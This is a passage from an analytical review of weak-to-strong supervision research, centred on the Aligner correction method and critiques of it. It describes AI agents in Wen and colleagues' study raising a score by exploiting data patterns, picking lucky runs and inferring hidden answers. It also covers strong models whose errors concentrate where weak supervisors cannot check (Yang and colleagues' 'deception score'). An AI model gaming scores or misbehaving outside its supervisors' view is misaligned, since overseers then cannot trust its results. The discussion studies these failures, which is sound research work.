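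A separate experiment provides something close to a ceiling for the smallest student. Ji and colleagues used SFT to train Alpaca-7B on the 50,000 corrections that had trained the Aligner. They compared this model only with Aligner-corrected answers, and the corrected answers were 23.1% more helpful and 0.4% more harmless. The student trained on the Aligner's labels was 15.1% less helpful than corrected answers but 5.4% more harmless. Taken at face value, these results mean the Aligner's labels were at least as good for training as the corrections it had learned from.

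This comparison is too indirect to be strong evidence, and the two experiments may not have used the same model. Ji and colleagues report that Aligner-7B's corrections improved Alpaca-7B's helpfulness by 6.2% in the weak-to-strong experiment and by 36.5% in their main results, on the same two test sets. The smallest student may be Alpaca2-7B, the name they use for a student of that size elsewhere in the preprint, or they may have generated the answers differently.

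For a more independent reference point, Ji and colleagues compared the two smaller students with Llama2-Chat models of the same size. Meta trained these with both SFT and RLHF, so they give some idea of how helpful a Llama 2 model can become with much more training. The 7-billion-parameter student was 30.0% less helpful than Llama2-7B-Chat and 17.5% more harmless. The 13-billion-parameter student was 11.4% less helpful than its counterpart and 20.8% more harmless. (The averages appear under the wrong headings in the preprint, but the results for each test set make clear which is which.)

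Llama2-Chat is not a strong ceiling, since Meta trained it on different data and the students beat it on harmlessness. Most of their lead came from HarmfulQA, and on BeaverTails they were only 1.4% and 4.1% more harmless. The comparison still suggests that models of this size could have answered the same questions considerably more helpfully, so training on the Aligner's labels probably left some of the students' ability unused. There is no such comparison for Alpaca2-70B.

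### Correction as scalable oversight

In the preprint, Ji and colleagues also connect Aligner to scalable oversight through iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. IDA starts with an AI assistant that has learned to act as a particular person would. In the amplification step, the person works with several copies of the assistant, and together they can do more than the person could alone. In the distillation step, a new assistant learns to do by itself what the whole team did. The process then repeats with copies of the new assistant.

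In Ji and colleagues' version, the Aligner amplifies the strong model by correcting its answers, and SFT distils the corrections back into the strong model. The cycle then repeats with the new model. For the process to keep making progress, the new model's corrected answers should be better than the old model's.

The stronger models did not improve overall. The new corrected answers were 10% to 12% more harmless than the old ones, but less helpful by 11.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 11.9% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 50.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Ji and colleagues call this "a consistent failure of IDA" and blame the trained models' cautious answers. They suggest that the Aligner's emphasis on safety conflicts with the original model's emphasis on usefulness.

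After one round of training, this Aligner could also improve the 7-billion-parameter student's answers only slightly, apparently because the student had already learned most of what the Aligner could teach. When the Aligner corrected the trained student's answers, helpfulness rose by only 2.4% and harmlessness by 6.0%. On BeaverTails, 604 of the 700 helpfulness comparisons were draws.

In IDA, the original proposal, the person gets more help as the assistants improve, so oversight can become stronger along with the system. An Aligner's judgment stays the same even as the drafts it receives improve, and it has no way to split up a hard problem or get help from the stronger model. Ji and colleagues leave IDA out of the published paper and mention only the method's potential for "iterative self-refinement".

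The published paper includes a more successful experiment with repeated training. Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca2-7B with ordinary RLHF and DPO on three successive sets of preference data. For comparison, they trained an Aligner on each set, had it correct Alpaca2-7B's answers, and used the pairs of original and corrected answers as new preference data. They expected this to work better because the pairs stay close to what the model writes. In ordinary repeated training, the preference data can drift away from the model's own answers, which makes the reward model less reliable.

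According to Ji and colleagues, ordinary training made the model more helpful but left it unsafe, while training with the Aligners improved safety and raised helpfulness in every round. They report these results only in a plot. They also don't explain why training on an Aligner's preference pairs increased helpfulness here, when the same kind of training greatly reduced it for Alpaca-7B in the weak-to-strong experiment.

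Even if the result is reliable, it isn't evidence that a fixed weak supervisor can keep improving a stronger model, because each round brought in outside information through a new Aligner trained on new preference data. The student had only 7 billion parameters, and the paper does not give the size of the Aligners.

### The two designs compared

| | OpenAI's experiments | Weak-to-strong correction by Ji and colleagues |
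|---|---|---|
| Label source | A small model fine-tuned on correct labels, working on new examples | An Aligner trained on corrections by people, GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat, apparently working on questions from its own training set |
| What the supervisor sees | The task alone | The question and a complete answer, probably the student's own |
| Task | Two-way classification, chess moves and predicting human preferences | Written answers, with tests on harmful questions |
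| Size gap | Up to about ten-million-fold in pretraining compute | From none to about fivefold in parameters |
| Measure | Performance against known correct answers, expressed as PGR | Net win rate against the same model before training, with GPT-4 as judge |
| Strong ceiling | The same student trained on correct labels | None reported; Llama2-Chat is a rough reference point for the two smaller students |

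## Which objections to weak-to-strong experiments also apply to correction?

Most criticism of weak-to-strong experiments concerns OpenAI's design, in which a small model labels examples by itself. None of the critics discussed here examines Aligner's weak-to-strong claim, so the applications to correction below are inferences from how the method works and what Ji and colleagues reported.

### Pretraining leakage

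Burns and colleagues raised the first problem themselves. Their strong students were pretrained on human-written text that probably contained many of the test tasks in some form, such as simple science questions on web forums. The weak labels may only have elicited answers the students had already learned in pretraining. A superhuman model might acquire its most important knowledge in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, with no examples of it in human writing. That knowledge could be harder to elicit, so the results may be too optimistic.

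The prompting results in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" make the worry more concrete. On seven language tasks, the models were given five labelled examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned. With correct labels, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after fine-tuning. With labels from a weak supervisor they did worse, but they still matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Five examples can't teach a model much about science or ethics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed in a form that was easy to draw out. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting with weak labels, so prompting doesn't account for the whole effect.

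The best reply is a small experiment in which Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. These models did significantly better than AlexNet, although they had never seen a classification label during pretraining. Weak labels can therefore elicit concepts that weren't labeled in pretraining. But people classify images easily, so the experiment doesn't show that the same thing would happen with knowledge people lack.

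This objection also applies to correction. The upstream models' training data already included plenty of human advice on how to refuse a request politely or comfort someone who is upset, and the Aligner itself was trained on data from people and GPT-4. The closest thing to a prompting test is the comparison with self-revision, which helped GPT-4 about as much as Aligner-7B did. GPT-4 could evidently already write more helpful answers, although the Aligner did add some improvement in harmlessness.

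Latent knowledge may be an even bigger problem for correction than for OpenAI's method. An Aligner works from a draft, so it can only preserve knowledge that the upstream model states there. Suppose a model internally represents the fact that a proposed drug is toxic but doesn't mention this in its answer. Weak labels for other drugs might teach the model to report toxicity in general. An Aligner that lacks this fact can't get it from the draft. Training the upstream model on corrections could elicit more latent knowledge, but only if the model generalizes beyond the corrected text, and Ji and colleagues' results gave little sign of that.

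### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A model pretrained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. If people then train it on their own labels, it may learn to answer as the labeller would instead of answering correctly. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models had no comparable training in predicting the output of small models. Imitation may therefore have been easier to avoid in their experiments than it will be in future.

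Imitation still reduced performance. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end. The researchers could identify that moment only because they had the correct answers.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a limit on how far a student's error can differ from its supervisor's. In simplified notation, it is

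$$\left|E_{\text{student}} - E_{\text{supervisor}}\right| \le C\sqrt{D}$$

Here each $E$ is the average distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct ones, $D$ is the distance between the supervisor's predictions and the student's, and $C$ is a positive constant. Both distances are KL divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. The student has to disagree with its supervisor to do better, but training on weak labels works by reducing that disagreement. As $D$ shrinks, the student's error approaches the supervisor's, so a more accurate supervisor also helps.

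They tested this on a dataset of preferences about harmlessness, with GPT-2-Base supervising larger GPT-2 models. With longer training, the accuracy of GPT-2-XL, the largest student, fell below its supervisor's 90.95%. They also have a more encouraging theorem, which guarantees that the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount the two disagree, but it needs stronger assumptions, including that the student's pretrained features are good enough to represent the correct solution. Both results concern classification and regression, so they are only a rough guide to models that write free text.

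Seeing the student's answer should reduce some of the supervisor's errors. In the formula, a correction based on a good draft starts with a lower error than an answer the small model wrote alone.

The mistakes that remain may be harder to remove, though. Burns and colleagues found that students generalize better when the supervisor's errors are difficult to imitate. If the Aligner corrects the student's own drafts, as Ji and colleagues probably had it do, then the student already makes any mistake the Aligner overlooks. Such mistakes are very easy for the student to imitate, and training on the corrected answers reinforces them.

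A corrector can also add its own errors. For example, Aligner-7B made GPT-4's answers slightly less truthful on TruthfulQA. A consistent bias, such as extra caution, may matter more than occasional mistakes because it appears in all the labels and the student can learn it easily. This would fit the finding that Ji and colleagues' student models gave answers that were less helpful but slightly more harmless than the corrected ones.

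It is hard to say which effect is larger. Researchers could find out by inserting known mistakes into the drafts and counting how many the Aligner repairs and how many new ones it introduces. They could then check whether a student trained on the corrections repeats the mistakes the Aligner missed.

### Elicitation and alignment

PGR measures how well a model answers questions that researchers can mark. Alignment also requires the model to behave well when its supervisor can't tell whether it is doing so, and a high PGR is not direct evidence that it will.

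*Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, makes a related objection. Its author argues that treating weak-to-strong generalization as an alignment strategy "feels like a type error", because OpenAI introduced it as a model of the problem of how people can supervise superhuman AI. The author adds that in some discussions the term seems to mean little more than the hope that a powerful model will generalize well from imperfect labels. One commenter agrees that it is a phenomenon and not a technique, but says that a procedure specifying how people give demonstrations and how the model learns from them could be a technique that uses the phenomenon. The commenter also argues that humans should still be the weak teacher in the end, even if a trusted smaller model supplies some of the data.

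Aligner is specific enough to count as a technique by this standard, but that doesn't address the more serious worry that a strong model might behave well only where its supervisor can judge it.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for this pattern. They had weak models teach strong models to prefer harmless responses, then added a second goal that conflicted with the first. In one version, the strong model received a direct reward for harmful predictions. In a more realistic version, it also trained on 4,000 examples of helpfulness. The researchers then took the test cases that the strong model got right without the conflicting goal but wrong with it. They count a model as "knowing" a case if, after training on correct labels, it gives the correct response a probability of at least 75%. Their "deception score" is the share of the selected cases that the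 strong model knew and the weak model did not.

The score would be zero if a student gave up only what it was unsure about or what its supervisor could check. In the reward-modelling experiments, it was around 0.2 or higher, and sometimes above 0.5 when GPT-2-Base was the supervisor. The score rose as the gap between the models widened. Some of this rise is automatic, because a stronger student knows more that its supervisor doesn't. But in the example the researchers examined, the score grew faster than the set of things only the student knew.

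"Deception" is a strong word for this result, because the score records where errors fall and doesn't measure intent. At least some of the result also has a simpler explanation. A supervisor gives weak or unreliable guidance on cases it doesn't understand, so a competing goal should change the student's behaviour most easily there. Yang and colleagues call their results without a conflicting goal ambiguous, since the student may just be learning from wrong labels. However, the pattern persisted when they used only the supervisor's correct, high-confidence labels, which is evidence that wrong labels aren't the whole explanation. Training through an intermediate model reduced the score somewhat.

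For safety purposes the intent may not matter much. Errors that collect where the supervisor can't see them are dangerous whatever the cause.

The same problem can affect correction. Aligner's training combines helpfulness and harmlessness, the two goals that conflict in Yang and colleagues' more realistic version. An Aligner also learns to leave good answers alone, so it will pass on a fault that it can't recognize. If an upstream model wrote a program with a subtle security flaw, a small Aligner might add a helpful explanation and copy the flaw unchanged. The answer would then appear to the user to have passed a check.

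Unlike training a student once, running an Aligner on every answer can catch faults that the Aligner recognizes but the upstream model's training failed to prevent. This protection might weaken if developers trained the upstream model to produce drafts that score well after correction, because the model could learn which faults get through. Research on weak-to-strong reward models has a similar gap. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike says that OpenAI had not yet studied how well such a model holds up when another model is optimized against it.

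### Does it matter who the supervisor is?

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (ICLR), found that a very small supervisor can work about as well as a very large one. They split about 100,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF into two halves. They trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on the human preferences in the first half, using SFT and then DPO, and used it to label the second half. They then trained a larger student on those labels in the same way. For comparison, they trained the same student on the original human labels for the second half, and on labels from other models.

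A separate reward model scored the students' answers. The table shows the results for a student with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored about 2.2 before any fine-tuning.

| Source of the labels | Student's average reward |
|---|---|
| OPT-125M, trained on human preferences | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B, trained on human preferences | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on human preferences | 4.91 |
| GPT-4, prompted only | 4.52 |
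| People | 4.63 |
| Human labels with random errors | 3.91 |

The differences between the first five rows are probably too small to rank the supervisors. When Tao and Li repeated the comparison with five other random splits, the averages were 4.81 for OPT-125M and 4.67 for people, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. Taken literally, those variances mean a typical result differs from the average by about 0.35, which is close to the largest gap among the five supervisors, 0.39.

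The last row shows that the supervisor matters to some extent. OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels only 60.6% of the time. When Tao and Li randomly reversed human labels to produce the same level of agreement, the student did much worse than it had with OPT-125M's labels. OPT-125M's disagreements were evidently not ordinary noise. In 44.3% of them, the reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher than the human one, and many of the others involved responses of similar quality.

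This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's poor results on reward modelling. Tao and Li argue that OpenAI used the wrong measure, because accuracy at predicting noisy human preferences is a poor guide to how well the final model writes. Their point is reasonable, but their own measure depends on a reward model's scores. GPT-4's ratings offer some support, since student models trained on OPT-125M's labels won about half of their comparisons with those trained on human labels.

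The study doesn't contradict the theory that a better supervisor produces a better student, because a smaller model can be the better supervisor. OPT-125M had trained on tens of thousands of human preferences for exactly this task, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. An Aligner likewise gets much of its judgment from the people and larger models that wrote its training data. Its success may therefore reflect that data more than the abilities of weak models.

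An improvement in the student is not enough to credit the Aligner, because training on any reasonable set of preferences might have produced much of the same gain. To isolate the Aligner's contribution, researchers would need to train the same student on corrections from several sources, such as people, GPT-4, the student itself and Aligners of different sizes. Ji and colleagues did only part of this, through an indirect comparison for their smallest student in which the Aligner's labels seemed at least as good as the original corrections.

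An Aligner's quality should matter more when it edits answers directly, because it writes the text that the user receives, whereas Tao and Li's supervisors only chose between two finished responses. The evidence on size is mixed. A larger Aligner improved Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness much more than a smaller one did, but a larger corrector made little difference to Llama3-70B-Instruct in Lou and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

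### The case for running the experiments

Burns and colleagues defend their setup as a way to make progress on some of the main difficulties before superhuman models exist. Researchers can use almost any pair of models and any task with known answers, without waiting for human labellers. They can also replace the unrealistic parts one at a time. For example, Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest models, or moving from classification to complicated written answers.

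Aligner was an early step towards written answers. Later work has taken the same step with tasks that are easier to score. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, describe a method called W2S-OPD, which uses the difference between two weak models to improve a stronger one. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score, called a logit. W2S-OPD combines the scores of three models:

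$$z_{\text{teacher}} = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

Here $z_{\text{base}}$ comes from a copy of the student frozen before training, $z^{+}$ from the better of the two weak models and $z^{-}$ from the worse one. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The student writes its own solutions, and training moves its prediction for each token towards the combined scores. The subtraction is meant to cancel the limitations the weak models share and leave the direction in which the better one improves.

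In the purest test, the weak models were untuned versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. They averaged 14.9% and 1.7% on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Both scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter student, but they raised its average from 17.0% to 23.0%. The gain in coding was only 1.2 points.

The headline result is much larger but less relevant to weak supervision. In that experiment, the better weak model was a 4-billion-parameter specialist already trained in mathematics through reinforcement learning. The student rose from 17.0% to 51.8%, passing the specialist's 48.8%. But the specialist was far better at this task than the student was before training, so it was weak only in size, much like an Aligner that has learned from GPT-4.

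Like correction, W2S-OPD uses weak models to supply a change to the student's own output instead of a complete answer. Its success gives some indirect support to the idea that a weak model's judgment of what is better can be useful even when its own answers are worse. Yu and colleagues could show this because mathematics problems have known answers. The method also needs a suitable $\alpha$. In their tests with the specialist, the student did worse than with ordinary distillation (training it to match the specialist directly) when $\alpha$ was too small, and performance also declined when it was too large. Choosing $\alpha$ would be difficult for a task that nobody can mark.

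Other researchers can also compare such methods under the same conditions. EleutherAI reproduced the original effect with open models, and *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) includes W2S-OPD among its baselines.

The study by Wen and colleagues is the strongest demonstration of both the benefits and the dangers of a measurable goal. Their AI agents' rapid gains in PGR depended on an automatic score, but the agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding data, selected lucky training runs, and used the scoring system to work out some of the hidden answers. The researchers had tried to make the datasets resistant to shortcuts and had not predicted any of these. They recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets. When they tested two methods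 this way, one worked in both mathematics and coding, while the other failed in coding because it relied on abilities the student lacked there.

Similar problems could affect research on correction, where GPT-4's verdicts can't be checked against a fixed set of correct answers. If researchers or AI agents optimized Aligners against those verdicts for long enough, they would probably find corrections that GPT-4 rates higher but that aren't better.
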